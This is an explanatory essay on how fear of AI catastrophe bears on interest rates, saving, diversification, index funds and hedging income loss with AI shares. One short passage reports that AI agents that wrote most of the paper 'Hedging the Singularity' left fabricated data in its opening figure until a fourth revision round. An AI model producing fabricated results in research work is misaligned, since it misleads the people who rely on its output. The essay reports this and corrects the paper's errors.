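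Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, used the first three terms of this equation to ask whether markets expect AI to transform the world:

r ≈ ρ + γg + p.

If people expect AI to make them much richer, they will want to spend some of that wealth early, so they save less and borrow more, which raises interest rates. If they expect AI to kill them, they also have less reason to save, which raises rates too. Long-term real rates should therefore be high if investors take either possibility seriously. In an earlier forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish observed that 30- to 50-year real rates were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or investors were badly underestimating it.

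Earlier studies had found a weak or even negative link between growth and interest rates. Chow and his coauthors compared countries and found that medium-term real rates are higher where people expect faster growth, and where growth later turns out to be faster. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, note that the earlier studies used shorter-term rates, other measures of inflation, or both. The comparison supports the part of the argument about growth, but it can't test the part about extinction because extinction risk is the same in every country.

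The two effects also differ greatly in size. If investors became certain that annual growth would jump from 2% to 30%, real rates would rise by 56 percentage points under the equation with γ = 2, which would be impossible to miss. Hubinger's extinction estimate would add about one percentage point.

Uncertainty also makes expectations of explosive growth much harder to detect in interest rates. Suppose investors think there is a 10% chance that AI will make everyone enormously rich within ten years. If it does, an extra dollar will be worth almost nothing to them, as it would be after extinction, but in the other 90% of cases a bond keeps its usual value. The price of a ten-year bond therefore falls by at most 10%, which adds only about one percentage point to its annual yield. Low rates are good evidence that investors aren't sure of explosive growth, but much weaker evidence that they think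 it has less than a 10% chance.

A change of one percentage point in interest rates is easy to miss among the effects of other forces, such as central bank policy, government borrowing and the age of the population. Barro's draft reports that the yield on ten-year American inflation-protected bonds ranged from 1.5% to 4.3% between January 1997 and February 2005, and nobody attributes those swings to changing fear of AI.

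Perhaps few traders believe in the risk. Market prices depend on the views people trade on, and the end of civilization does not come up in S&P analyst Naveen Sarma's meetings with investors. If most investors have never considered the risk, low rates result from inattention and are not evidence that the risk is small.

The few investors who do believe in the risk can't easily correct bond prices. They could short long-term bonds by borrowing and selling them, hoping to buy them back for less. If the yield on a single-payment 30-year bond rose by one percentage point, its price would fall by about a quarter, so the profit could be large. But they would have to pay the lender any interest due on the bonds and post collateral while they waited, perhaps for years. They would benefit only if other investors changed their minds early enough for them to spend the profit.

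A more basic problem with treating economic growth as a single number is that growth "is not really one thing", as Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues. AI might make existing goods cheaper, but it might also create new ones. Someone who expects a very expensive treatment for aging in 2040 has a reason to save for it, even if she expects to be rich by then.

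Predictions also depend on who is assumed to gain from AI. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which automation takes wages away from workers and gives households a share of the automated labor according to their wealth at the time. Households therefore compete to accumulate wealth beforehand, which raises one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without this competition. Later work by Maresca, which Andrews and Farboodi cite, describes how good news about AI can lower bond yields because the households that set bond prices expect to be worse off. Anyone who wants to infer beliefs from interest rates must first choose between such models.

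### Bond yields around the release of new models

Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied how interest rates changed around news about AI, rather than whether rates were high or low. They took 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, and measured US government bond yields from 30 trading days before each date to 30 trading days after it.

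Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Most of the fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, possibly because outsiders had already tried some of the models. (An MIT Sloan article on an earlier version of the study, which covered 15 releases, describes bond prices as falling. Yields fell, so prices rose.)

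To test whether the fall in yields was due to chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same calendar years and counted how often yields moved as much around them. In a second test, they compared the real release dates with bond yields from earlier and later periods. With windows of 15 trading days on each side, a fall this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time on the first test and 8% on the second, after adjusting for the number of maturities examined. For the longer windows the figures were 13% and 15%, which most economists would not call significant.

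They also sorted the releases using forecasts from Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events. For 17 of the releases, the forecast arrival of general AI moved closer around the release date, and for 13 it moved further away. Yields fell mainly around the first group. That makes coincidence less likely, although one might have expected yields to rise around the disappointing releases, and they did not.

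Yields fell when new AI models were released, which is awkward for the interest-rate argument. They should have risen if the releases had made investors expect faster growth or a greater risk of extinction. In the simplest version of the pricing model, with γ = 2, the fall implies that the average release either lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or lowered the annual probability of an extreme outcome (extinction or limitless abundance) by 0.098 percentage points. The second number is twice the first because growth is multiplied by γ in the equation.

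Extinction fears are unlikely to account for much of this. If 30 releases each lowered the annual probability of extinction by 0.098 percentage points, the total drop would be 2.9 points. Investors would have needed to start in 2022 with an estimate almost three times Hubinger's, unless their estimates rose again between releases. Andrews and Farboodi also compared ordinary government bonds with inflation-protected ones due on the same date. A change in extinction risk should move both prices by the same percentage and leave their ratio unchanged. The ratio changed at long maturities, so something else must have affected prices, probably including lower expected inflation.

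Several explanations don't require pessimism about growth. If AI enriches people who already save a great deal, they may buy more safe bonds. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, a post describing research with the economists Howard Kung and James Paron, offers another explanation, that AI growth would improve the government's finances and so make its debt safer. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* cites both better public finances and precautionary saving. PIMCO, a bond manager whose clients would gain from lower rates, expects AI to lower real rates over the medium term even if it raises growth in the long run.

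Dan Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) calls the fall in yields a puzzle. As Andrews and Farboodi summarize his results, yields fall when a company releases a model that it keeps under its own control and rise when it releases one that anyone can download. This pattern fits the idea that investors care who will receive the gains, but it would be hard to explain if every new model only changed the expected date of extinction.

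The evidence is still limited. More than half of the 30 dates are in 2025, when the measurement windows overlap heavily, and one date came four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Removing any single date changes the result little, but removing certain pairs or trios makes it statistically insignificant. The S&P 500 and Nvidia shares showed no clear response to either kind of release. The study is reasonable evidence that bond investors respond to AI news, but it gives almost no information about how likely they think extinction is.

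### How much less to save for retirement

The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) asks whether a pension would then be worth investing in. A household can answer that question without knowing how bond investors judge the risk.

Let x be the chance that extinction comes before retirement, and assume that the return on savings just makes up for ordinary impatience. A dollar spent now is worth c_now^(−γ), using the utility formula from the previous section. A dollar saved for retirement is worth (1 − x) × c_later^(−γ), because the saver may never spend it. She has the best plan when the two are equal, which gives

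c_later / c_now = (1 − x)^(1/γ).

With x = 10%, she should plan to spend about 5% less per year in retirement than she spends now if γ = 2, and 2.6% less if γ = 4. The adjustment is small because she will probably survive, and if she does, she will need the money just as much.

Saving rates can change by more than this, since savings are what is left after spending. The table gives the share of pay that a worker should save at age 30. She will work until 65 on constant pay and live to 90 unless extinction comes first. She has no savings or public pension, and both her real return and her impatience are 3% a year.

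| Annual extinction probability | Saving rate if γ = 2 | Saving rate if γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 22.1% | 22.1% |
| 0.04%, permanent | 21.8% | 22.0% |
| 1.05% for ten years, then zero | 18.6% | 20.4% |
| 1.05%, permanent | 13.1% | 17.7% |

She should hardly change anything if she accepts the AI specialists' figure. If she accepts Hubinger's, and the danger passes after ten years and γ is 2, she saves about a sixth less at first. If she is still alive at 40, she then saves slightly more than she would have without the risk, to make up for the earlier spending. Only a permanent risk of this size justifies a drastic cut in saving, and such a risk would mean a 31% chance of extinction before she turned 65.

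The risk of extinction gives a saver a reason to spend more now, because she enjoys a holiday this year whether or not the world ends later, but her pension is useful only if it doesn't. Some people argue that she should ignore extinction and plan for the future in which planning can help, but this overlooks the spending she gives up by saving even if the world ends.

The calculation leaves out two better reasons for caution. If real interest rates had already risen by the full 1.05 percentage points, they would compensate her for the risk, and she would have no reason to shift spending toward the present. Also, if her employer adds 50 cents to each dollar she contributes, the match is worth taking for money she will spend at 65, unless the chance of extinction by then exceeds about one-third.

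The largest omission is that AI could make her poorer without killing her. She could lose her wages to automation, or survive a catastrophe that leaves the economy much poorer, and in either case her savings would help. A dollar is worth much more to someone who has lost half her income, so even a small chance of such a loss can outweigh a larger chance of extinction when she decides how much to save, as it does in the interest-rate equation. Someone who fears AI in general may therefore have good reason to save more.

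### Saving in the shadow of nuclear war

The best historical test of whether people save less when they fear the end of the world comes from the Cold War. *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War* (1982), by the economist Joel Slemrod, used American data. All of its tests linked a greater threat of nuclear war to a markedly lower rate of private saving, although Slemrod did not consider them conclusive. His *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986) added measures of the perceived threat to a standard statistical model of saving. As in the pension calculation, the reasoning was that people who expect a shorter future have less reason to put off spending.

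Barro considered measuring the threat with the "doomsday clock", which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* sets closer to midnight when its experts think the danger has grown. He decided against it because he thought the people who set it always treated a tougher foreign policy as more dangerous and disarmament as safer. Even if they judged the danger well, ordinary savers might not have shared their view. A single country's history also includes few independent changes in the threat, and many other things that affect saving changed over the same decades.

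Slemrod (1990), in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, instead used opinion polls to compare 19 rich countries between 1981 and 1984. After he allowed for other influences, the net private saving rate was 4.1 percentage points lower where the share of people who thought a world war likely was 10 percent higher.

That effect is too large to take literally. If the extra worriers were a tenth of the population and nobody else changed their saving, each of them would have had to cut saving by about 41% of income, more than most people save. The poll answers may also have reflected milder fears among everyone else. It seems at least as likely that countries with gloomier populations also differed in other ways, such as their pensions or recent inflation, and 19 observations are too few to separate these effects.

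Russett and Slemrod, in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, avoided part of this problem by comparing individuals. In telephone surveys in April and October 1990, people who said they were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving and planned to save less. The link remained after controlling for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics. But the study was observational, so some unmeasured trait could have made the same people both more afraid and less likely to save.

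None of these studies isolates extinction risk. Some people who feared a nuclear war in the 1980s presumably expected to die in it, and others expected to live through it in a ruined country. The second group had reason to save more, at least in a form that would survive the war. If the negative link is real, either most people imagined something close to the end of the world, or fear led them to spend for reasons the economic model doesn't include.

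## Diversification when every holding can fail together

An investor can't hedge against extinction, and the risk of it gives her only a modest reason to save less, but she still has to decide which companies to own. The usual advice is to own a small piece of everything. This protects her almost completely against a disaster at a single company, but it helps with the other outcomes only if some of her holdings keep their value while others lose it.

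### What spreading money removes

Investors usually measure a share's risk by its volatility, σ, the standard deviation of its yearly return. A share with a volatility of 30% returns within 30 percentage points of its average in about two years out of three. Correlation, ρ, measures how closely two shares move together, from 0 if their returns are unrelated to 1 if they move in lockstep.

Suppose an investor divides her money equally among n shares with the same volatility, and every pair has the same correlation. The variance of her portfolio (its volatility squared) is a sum of n terms for the individual shares, each equal to σ²/n², and n(n − 1) terms for the pairs, each equal to ρσ²/n². That gives

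portfolio variance = σ²[1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ].

As n grows, the 1/n terms vanish and the variance approaches σ²ρ. The portfolio's volatility therefore can't fall below σ√ρ, however many shares she buys. The table shows the portfolio's volatility when each share has a volatility of 30%.

| Number of shares | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 9.5% | 18.2% | 27.2% |
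| 50 | 4.2% | 16.8% | 26.9% |
| 500 | 1.3% | 16.5% | 26.8% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 16.4% | 26.8% |

At a correlation of 0.3, diversification removes almost half the volatility, and nearly all of that reduction comes from the first 50 shares. At 0.8, it removes about a tenth. The remaining volatility is systematic risk, which moves most assets together. If the correlation is 1, the bracket in the formula equals 1 for any n, so 500 shares are as risky as one.

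A political ban on advanced AI would hit many of an investor's 500 companies on the same day, so she would need to know how strongly their values would move together then.

### Why calm years are a poor guide

Investors estimate correlations from past returns, most of which come from ordinary days. Suppose every share's return has a market-wide part with a volatility of 15% and a company-specific part with a volatility of 26%. Variances add, so each share's total volatility is 30%, and any two shares have a correlation of 0.15²/0.30², or 0.25. If a crisis triples the volatility of the market-wide part and doesn't change the company-specific part, the correlation rises to 0.75, even though no company has any new connection to another.

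In this example, the crisis raises the volatility of a single share from 30% to 52%. The volatility of a fully diversified portfolio triples, from 15% to 45%, because all of it comes from market-wide movements. The diversified portfolio is still less volatile than the single share, but the gap narrows from 15 percentage points to 7.

Correlation also summarizes all days in one number, so it can hide what happens on the worst ones. Tail dependence is the tendency of assets to suffer extreme losses at the same time, even if they move separately on ordinary days. For two shares, A and B, statisticians define it as

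λ = the limit, as q approaches 0, of P(B has one of its worst q days, given that A has one of its own).

Under the normal distribution, the bell curve behind many standard risk models, λ is zero for any correlation below 1, so the most extreme losses of two shares almost never coincide. The t-distribution, a common fat-tailed alternative, multiplies a pair of normal returns by the same random number, which is occasionally large. When it is, both shares can make very large moves together.

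The next table compares the two models for a pair of shares with a correlation of 0.5. The fat-tailed model has four degrees of freedom, which makes extreme days fairly common.

| How bad A's day is | Chance that B's day is as bad, normal model | Chance that B's day is as bad, fat-tailed model |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 1 in 20 | 24% | 34% |
| Worst 1 in 100 | 13% | 29% |
| Worst 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 26% |
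| The limit, λ | 0% | 25% |

With five shares instead of two, the normal model implies that all five have one of their worst 1% of days on the same day about once in 53 years, while the fat-tailed model implies about once in seven years. The correlation is 0.5 in both models, so measuring it alone would not reveal this difference.

Even ten years of trading contain only two or three 1-in-1,000 days for each share, so investors have very few joint disasters to count. Nobody has market data from an AI catastrophe or a ban on AI, so an estimate of tail dependence for those events is mostly judgment.

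Past crises show that an investor who owns thousands of companies can still suffer very large losses. Norges Bank Investment Management, part of Norway's central bank, manages the country's roughly $2 trillion oil fund. Its *Stress testing* applies the price moves of past crises to the fund's holdings at the end of 2025. In a repeat of the 2008 financial crisis, the fund's shares would lose 40.9% of their value in ten months, while its bonds would gain 0.9%. In a repeat of February and March 2020, when Covid spread, the shares would lose 18.3% in two months and the bonds would gain 0.3%.

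Bonds kept their value in both replays but gained far too little to offset the losses on the shares. In a repeat of the first nine months of 2022, when central banks raised interest rates quickly, the shares would lose 21.5% and the bonds 14.4%.

### How AI comes to fill an index fund

Most large indexes weight companies by market value, so a company makes up a larger share of an index fund as its price rises relative to others. Investors' exposure to AI can therefore grow without anyone deciding to bet on it. Norges Bank wrote in a letter to Norway's finance ministry, *Geopolitical risk and concentration risk in the equity index*, that the concentration of the world share index has increased in recent years, mainly because of the American market and expectations about AI. It has been similarly high before, including in the 1980s and around 2000.

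Having a few very large companies in an index reduces diversification only slightly by itself. Economists measure concentration by the effective number of companies, 1/Σw², where w is each company's weight. If ten companies each make up 3% of an index and 700 others share the rest equally, the effective number is about 103. With a correlation of 0.3, the variance formula gives a volatility of 16.6% for 103 equal holdings, compared with 16.5% for 710.

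Norges Bank got a similar result when it recalculated a world index from 1994 to 2026 with a limit on the weight of any one company. A limit of 0.25% would have restricted 63 companies on average. It would have raised annual volatility from 15.36% to 15.61% and lowered the annual return from 8.80% to 8.67%.

The biggest companies share sources of risk. Norges Bank named the return on AI infrastructure, American technology regulation and access to advanced chips. These shared risks raise the correlation between holdings, ρ. Trimming individual companies barely changes it, because the money goes to other companies with some of the same exposure.

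A single figure for the weight of AI in an index would be misleading because the share prices of companies outside the official technology sector also reflect expectations of large benefits from AI. A limit on technology holdings would miss these companies, and a limit on each company would stop working if a large one split in two. For these reasons, the bank advised against such limits and wrote that the fund must accept the risk.

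Historical returns give only mild support for treating high concentration as a warning. Since 1926, American shares have beaten a risk-free investment by an average of 7.6 percentage points a year in the decade after periods of high concentration, and by 6.5 points after periods of low concentration. Over the last 50 years, the averages were 7.4 points after high concentration and 7.6 after low, but the worst decades differed much more. In the worst decade after high concentration, shares trailed the risk-free investment by 5.5 points a year, while in the worst decade after low concentration they beat it by 2.6 points. Fifty years contain only five separate decades, so this difference may come from one episode, the dotcom crash.

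### How Anthropic entered the indexes

Index funds used to have months before they had to buy a newly listed company. Many index providers now have rules that let very large companies enter an index about five to 15 trading days after listing, according to Vanguard's *Mega IPOs and index investing*. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* reports that MSCI, whose indexes many global funds follow, announced that it would add Anthropic's shares at the close of 30 November, 11 days after they began trading, and that its competitor FTSE Russell chose 21 December. Nasdaq chose the same date as FTSE Russell for the Nasdaq-100, an index of 100 large non-financial companies listed on its exchange.

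Funds and other products that track the Nasdaq-100 have more than $800 billion in assets. JPMorgan estimates they would have to buy over $12 billion of Anthropic shares, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Eyes $12 Billion In Passive Buying On Nasdaq-100 Spot* (2026). Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) gives half that figure. Dividing each estimate by $800 billion puts Anthropic's weight in the index at about 0.75% to 1.5%, so someone with $10,000 in a Nasdaq-100 fund would own about $75 to $150 of Anthropic.

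The weight in global indexes is smaller at first, because their providers usually count only the free float, the shares outside investors can buy. Anthropic had sold about 980 million shares to the public by its first day of trading, according to Asianet Newsable. At that day's closing price, they were worth about $95 billion, or 5% of a valuation of roughly $1.8 trillion. If founders, employees and early backers sell more of their shares over the next few years, index funds will have to buy some of them, even if the price stays the same.

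The S&P 500 still requires a longer trading history, so a fund that follows it can't hold Anthropic yet. But the fund's investors already own part of Anthropic through Google and Nvidia, which bought stock alongside the public offering.

Index funds may also make shares move together more. The European Central Bank noted in 2024 that evidence suggests they do, presumably because a fund buys or sells shares of every company in it at once when investors add or withdraw money.

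### Contracts, cross-holdings and loans

AI companies are linked by investments and sales as well as by investor sentiment. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer. The developer spends the money on computing power from a cloud company, which spends $6 billion of it on chips from the chipmaker. The chipmaker reports $6 billion of sales that its own investment paid for. If the developer fails, the chipmaker loses both its stake and a source of sales. The cloud company has data centers with no tenant, and the lender that financed them may not be repaid. An investor who owned all three companies and the loan would have four holdings that lose value for the same reason.

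Real financing arrangements are much harder to follow. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) says that interlinked ownership and mutual commitments to buy and lend make AI financing opaque, and that circular financing hides how much real demand there is. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one area is increasingly likely to spread to another. Nvidia has promised to support the obligations of other companies in the AI supply chain, according to Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026). Those promises help its customers borrow, but Nvidia may have to honor them just as its own sales are falling.

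The $4 trillion in that headline is the Bank of England's estimate for the hyperscalers, the few technology companies that run vast data centers. The Chinese-language World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫* explains that the figure combines their debts with commitments that don't appear as debts in their accounts. Often a separate company borrows the money and builds the data center, and the hyperscaler signs a lease or guarantees part of the debt. The tenant's ability to pay may depend on AI revenue, even though the lender seems to depend only on a building and a tenant.

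Bondholders are exposed to AI risk too. The Bank of England expected hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all new bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). An investor who sells technology shares to buy a broad corporate bond fund lends some of the money to the same companies. Her bonds are safer than shares, but an industry shutdown could hurt both.

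Investors who borrow to buy assets can spread losses further. If their AI shares fall, lenders may demand cash, and the investors may have to sell whatever they can, including government bonds. Assets with no connection to AI then fall because the same investors are selling them.

So far there is little evidence of such spreading. Shares in the Nasdaq Composite, a broad index of shares on the Nasdaq exchange, lost more than $4 trillion in value in one week of November 2026 before partly recovering, but World Journal reports that the Bank of England saw no major effect on wider financial markets. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* reports that major share indexes fell only about 4% to 6% over three months.

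On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, the S&P 500 fell 2% and all 11 of its sectors lost value, according to Hindustan Times. But investors were also worried about rising interest rates and a war in the Middle East, so the fall doesn't prove that AI was the cause. A moderate fall is also a poor guide to what would happen after a ban.

### Norway's stress test

Norges Bank Investment Management also tests its fund against hypothetical crises. In its "AI correction" scenario, companies' huge spending on AI fails to raise productivity. Investors expect lower profits and demand a higher return for owning shares, and the damage spreads as people feel poorer and financing becomes scarce. Central banks respond by cutting short-term interest rates, and long-term rates fall somewhat.

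The fund's analysts estimate how this scenario would change five drivers of prices: dividend growth, the extra return investors demand on shares, expected inflation, real interest rates and the extra yield on long-term bonds. They then calculate what each part of the fund would be worth.

| Part of the fund | Value before, billions of kroner | Change | Gain or loss, billions of kroner |
|---|---|---|---|
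| Shares | 14,844 | −53% | −7,888 |
| Bonds | 5,655 | +10% | +582 |
| Real assets, such as property | 853 | −16% | −133 |
| Whole fund | 21,286 | −35% | −7,439 |

A similar scenario a year earlier produced a loss of 18%. The analysts made the new scenario more severe because the AI build-up and the concentration of the market had both increased since then. The increase from 18% to 35% therefore partly reflects their choice of scenario. They describe such scenarios as relatively unlikely but give no probability.

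The result depends heavily on central banks intervening. Without the 10% gain on bonds, the fund would lose about 38%. If bonds instead fell by 14.4%, as in the replay of 2022, it would lose about 42%. Such a fall looked less remote in late 2026, because inflation was rising and major central banks were raising rates. Higher rates give them more room to cut, but they may hesitate while prices are rising quickly.

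The scenario models a market correction, not a catastrophe. AI disappoints, but nobody is hurt, no government bans anything, and exchanges keep working. The scenario is a rough guide to share prices in an industry shutdown, where expected profits from AI would also collapse. A survivable catastrophe could also harm workers and damage factories and public finances. Displacement would be almost the opposite of the scenario, since AI would succeed.

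### One portfolio under three policies

To see what choosing shares can achieve, suppose an investor has $100,000 in a world share index. She can keep the whole index, exclude AI developers, or exclude every company with substantial AI exposure, including chipmakers and cloud companies. If she excludes a group, she spreads the money across the remaining companies in proportion to their size.

This example assumes that developers make up 10% of the index, other AI-exposed companies 30% and the remaining companies 60%. The price changes below are also assumptions. In an industry shutdown, the index loses 53%, the same as in Norway's scenario.

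| Outcome | Developers | Other AI-exposed companies | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company disaster | One, with 2% of the index, falls to zero; rivals gain 5% | No change | No change |
| Industry shutdown | −80% | −70% | −40% |
| Displacement | +150% | +60% | −10% |
| Survivable catastrophe | −90% | −80% | −60% |
| Extinction-level outcome | No price | No price | No price |

Her $100,000 would then become:

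| Outcome | Hold the index | Exclude developers | Exclude all AI-exposed companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company disaster | $98,400 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Industry shutdown | $47,000 | $50,000 | $60,000 |
| Displacement | $127,000 | $113,300 | $90,000 |
| Survivable catastrophe | $31,000 | $33,300 | $40,000 |
| Extinction-level outcome | No owner or market | No owner or market | No owner or market |

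Excluding a group with weight w changes the portfolio's return by w × (return on the rest − return on the group). Excluding developers therefore can't help much when they are only 10% of the index and everything else is also falling. In a company disaster, it saves the investor $1,600, a loss she could easily have afforded. In an industry shutdown, it saves $3,000 of a $53,000 loss, because after the exclusion a third of her money is in chipmakers, cloud companies and others that depend on AI.

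Excluding all AI-exposed companies saves $13,000 in a shutdown if other companies fall by 40%. If they fell by only 15%, it would save $23,000, because the investor who excluded AI would have $85,000 left and the index investor would have $62,000. The value of exclusion therefore depends on how far the rest of the market falls when AI companies crash, and nobody can measure this tail dependence in advance.

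Excluding AI exposure cleanly would also be hard. The investor would need to decide whether to keep banks that lend to data centers, utilities that supply their power, and ordinary firms whose share prices assume savings from AI. The more of these she keeps, the closer her portfolio gets to the index. If she drops them all, she may own too few industries to be well diversified against other risks.

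Government bonds may protect her better. If she put 30% of her money in bonds that gained 10% in a shutdown and kept the rest in the whole index, she would have $65,900 left, more than if she had held only non-AI shares. If the bonds lost 14.4% instead, she would have about $58,600, slightly less than with only non-AI shares. She would also still own AI shares if they did well.

No choice of shares protects an investor from extinction. Selling AI shares passes them to another owner, and unless the sale puts pressure on the developer, it goes on building the same systems. The annual probability of extinction is the same for the buyer, the seller, and people who have never owned shares.

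Displacement is the outcome in which excluding AI could do real harm. On these numbers, the investor who excluded every AI-exposed company ends up $37,000 behind the one who held the index. If displacement and an industry shutdown were the only possible outcomes, a shutdown would have to be almost three times as likely as displacement for her to come out ahead on average. The gap would be much smaller if competition or taxes took away the profits from AI. If AI-exposed companies gained nothing and all other companies still lost 10%, the index would fall by 6%, and she would be $4,000 behind. But she might also lose her wages to AI in the same years that her savings miss the gains.

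## AI shares as a hedge against losing one's income

A worker who expects to lose income to AI has a reason to own AI shares even if she doesn't think they are cheap. The companies whose AI replaces her will probably earn a great deal, so her shares should rise as her pay falls.

Economists worked out this argument before anyone applied it to AI. *Displacement risk and asset returns* (Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas, 2012) models an economy in which each new generation brings inventions and starts firms that compete with existing ones. This reduces the existing firms' profits and the value of older workers' skills. Those workers can't protect themselves by buying shares in future firms, because the founders may still be at school and have no shares to sell.

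Gârleanu and colleagues call this danger displacement risk. Owning every existing company doesn't remove it, since innovation threatens them all. A worker's best available hedge is growth stocks, which are shares in existing companies that have a good chance of profiting from new technology. If many investors want that protection, they will pay more for growth stocks and accept a lower average return. Gârleanu and colleagues used differences in consumption between generations to estimate the size of the risk, and found support for their model.

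### A household that gets poorer as the economy grows

Chen applied the argument to a sudden jump in AI productivity. In his model, a typical household receives a share α of everything the economy consumes, and the owners of private AI companies receive the rest. Total consumption grows by 2% a year, and each year there is a probability p of a jump. If people survive the jump, total consumption rises by 50% but the household's share halves. Its consumption is then

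0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75

of what it was before. The economy has grown by half and the typical household is a quarter poorer, which makes this a clear case of displacement. With a risk aversion γ of 4, an extra dollar is now worth about 3.2 times as much to the household.

AI companies listed on the stock market start with 15% of all dividends. The jump gives them a fifth of the other companies' portion as well, which brings them to 32%. Total dividends also rise by half, so AI dividends grow by a factor of

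(0.32 / 0.15) × 1.5 = 3.2.

Other companies' dividends grow by only 20%, so AI shares pay much more when the household most needs money. The household therefore bids up the price of AI shares in advance.

The household can't buy founders' stakes or shares in private AI companies. If it could, it would insure itself fully against the jump, and listed AI shares would lose most of their extra value. Economists call this a missing market. It causes most of the price gap in the table, which shows share prices as multiples of the yearly dividend.

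| Annual chance of a jump | AI shares, no extinction | Other shares, no extinction | AI shares, 20% of jumps cause extinction | Other shares, 20% of jumps cause extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 10.2 | 9.7 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 13.8 | 10.6 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 20.5 | 12.0 |

If there were no chance of a jump, both kinds of share would trade at about 9.5 times dividends. With a 1% annual chance of a jump and no extinction risk, AI shares trade at 26.5 times dividends and other shares at 13.3.

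The household pays for this protection through lower returns. At those prices, AI shares return about 5.8% in a year without a jump, while other shares return 9.7%. With the 1% chance of a jump included, the average returns are 7.3% and 9.9%, so the household gives up 2.6 percentage points a year on average on the money it holds in AI shares.

### Why extinction risk weakens the hedge

If a fifth of the jumps kill everyone, the price of AI shares falls from 26.5 to 20.5 times dividends, and that of other shares from 13.3 to 12.0. The household buys AI shares for the large dividends they pay after a jump, but in a fifth of jumps it doesn't survive to collect them. Other shares fall less because their dividends gain less from a jump.

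The size of the fall depends on how extinction enters the model. Chen keeps the total chance of a jump at 1%, so a higher chance of extinction means a lower chance of survivable displacement. If displacement instead keeps its full 1% chance and extinction adds another 0.25% a year, the same equations give 25.2 for AI shares and 12.8 for others, only slightly below the figures without extinction. Extinction risk therefore weakens demand for the hedge mainly if it replaces displacement risk.

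### A paper written mostly by AI agents

AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Code software wrote most of *Hedging the Singularity*. Chen chose the best of five drafts, ran further rounds of automated testing and revision, and corrected a few errors by hand. He says the agents didn't remove fabricated data from the opening figure until the fourth round.

In his preface, Chen acknowledges two of the faults that remain in the finished paper. The paper sets consumption to zero after extinction, and he says Proposition 3 is incorrect as written.

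Neither fault affects the prices in the table, because they don't depend on Proposition 3 and the extinction term drops out of the price equation. Solving that equation again from the stated assumptions gives the same four figures for a 1% chance of a jump. However, the simpler formula in Proposition 1 is inaccurate for AI shares. It assumes that their price is the same multiple of dividends before and after a jump, and with the same inputs it gives a multiple of about 76 instead of 26.5. The multiple should fall to about 19.5 after the first jump, because AI companies that already receive 32% of all dividends have less room to grow.

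Proposition 2, that extinction risk narrows the gap between AI shares and other shares, also still holds as long as the total chance of a jump stays fixed.

According to Proposition 3, a household that can't hedge may choose to block AI even if the winners would gain more than the losers lose. Chen writes that this holds if extinction is left out. The published version gives extinction a utility of zero, but with γ above 1 the utility formula gives every living household negative utility, so extinction would count as better than any life.

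In the paper's example, 70% of survivable jumps make the household richer, but it would still permanently give up 1% of its consumption to stop AI. This result holds even without extinction, but it assumes a γ of 10. With the γ of 4 used for the price table, the household would let AI go ahead. The proposition therefore only weakly supports the paper's suggestion that calls to halt AI may partly come from people who can't hedge their incomes.

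Even the model's sound results depend on a hypothetical event. Nobody knows whether a jump in AI productivity would halve the typical household's share of consumption, or whether listed companies would collect so much of the gain. The model shows that AI shares could be worth a high price as a hedge, but not that this is why they are expensive today.

### How many shares a worker would need

A 40-year-old who earns $60,000 a year and plans to work for another 25 years has future wages worth about $1.04 million today, discounted at 3% a year. If AI permanently halves her pay, she loses about $520,000 of that.

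In Chen's model with a 1% annual chance of a jump and no extinction risk, the price of an AI share rises by about 135% when the jump comes. To cover her lost income, a worker would need to own roughly $390,000 of AI shares beforehand. If she has $50,000 in savings and puts all of it into AI shares, she gains $67,500, or 13% of her loss. She would also have no other savings if the government banned advanced AI instead.

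Young workers have the most future wages to lose and usually the least money to invest, so most of them could cover only a small part of the loss by buying AI shares.

### Who collects the gains

A worker can also be right about AI and still own the wrong companies. Anthropic's founders, employees and early backers made most of their gains before the public could buy shares. The listing only partly filled the missing market, because the public owns just a small part of the company and the firm that eventually automates her job may not exist yet. In *Weekend reading first they came for the call centres*, the personal finance site Monevator cites the dotcom years as a warning, since the internet did change the world but investors who missed Amazon lagged the market. Monevator still favors owning some technology shares, arguing that it is better to "own the robots" than to leave them to someone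 else.

Competition could also pass the gains to customers. If several developers offer similar models, the price of using them may fall close to the cost of running them. Businesses that use AI would then save on wages and pass some of the savings on to shoppers through lower prices. A worker who has lost her job would benefit from cheaper goods, but her AI shares might barely rise.

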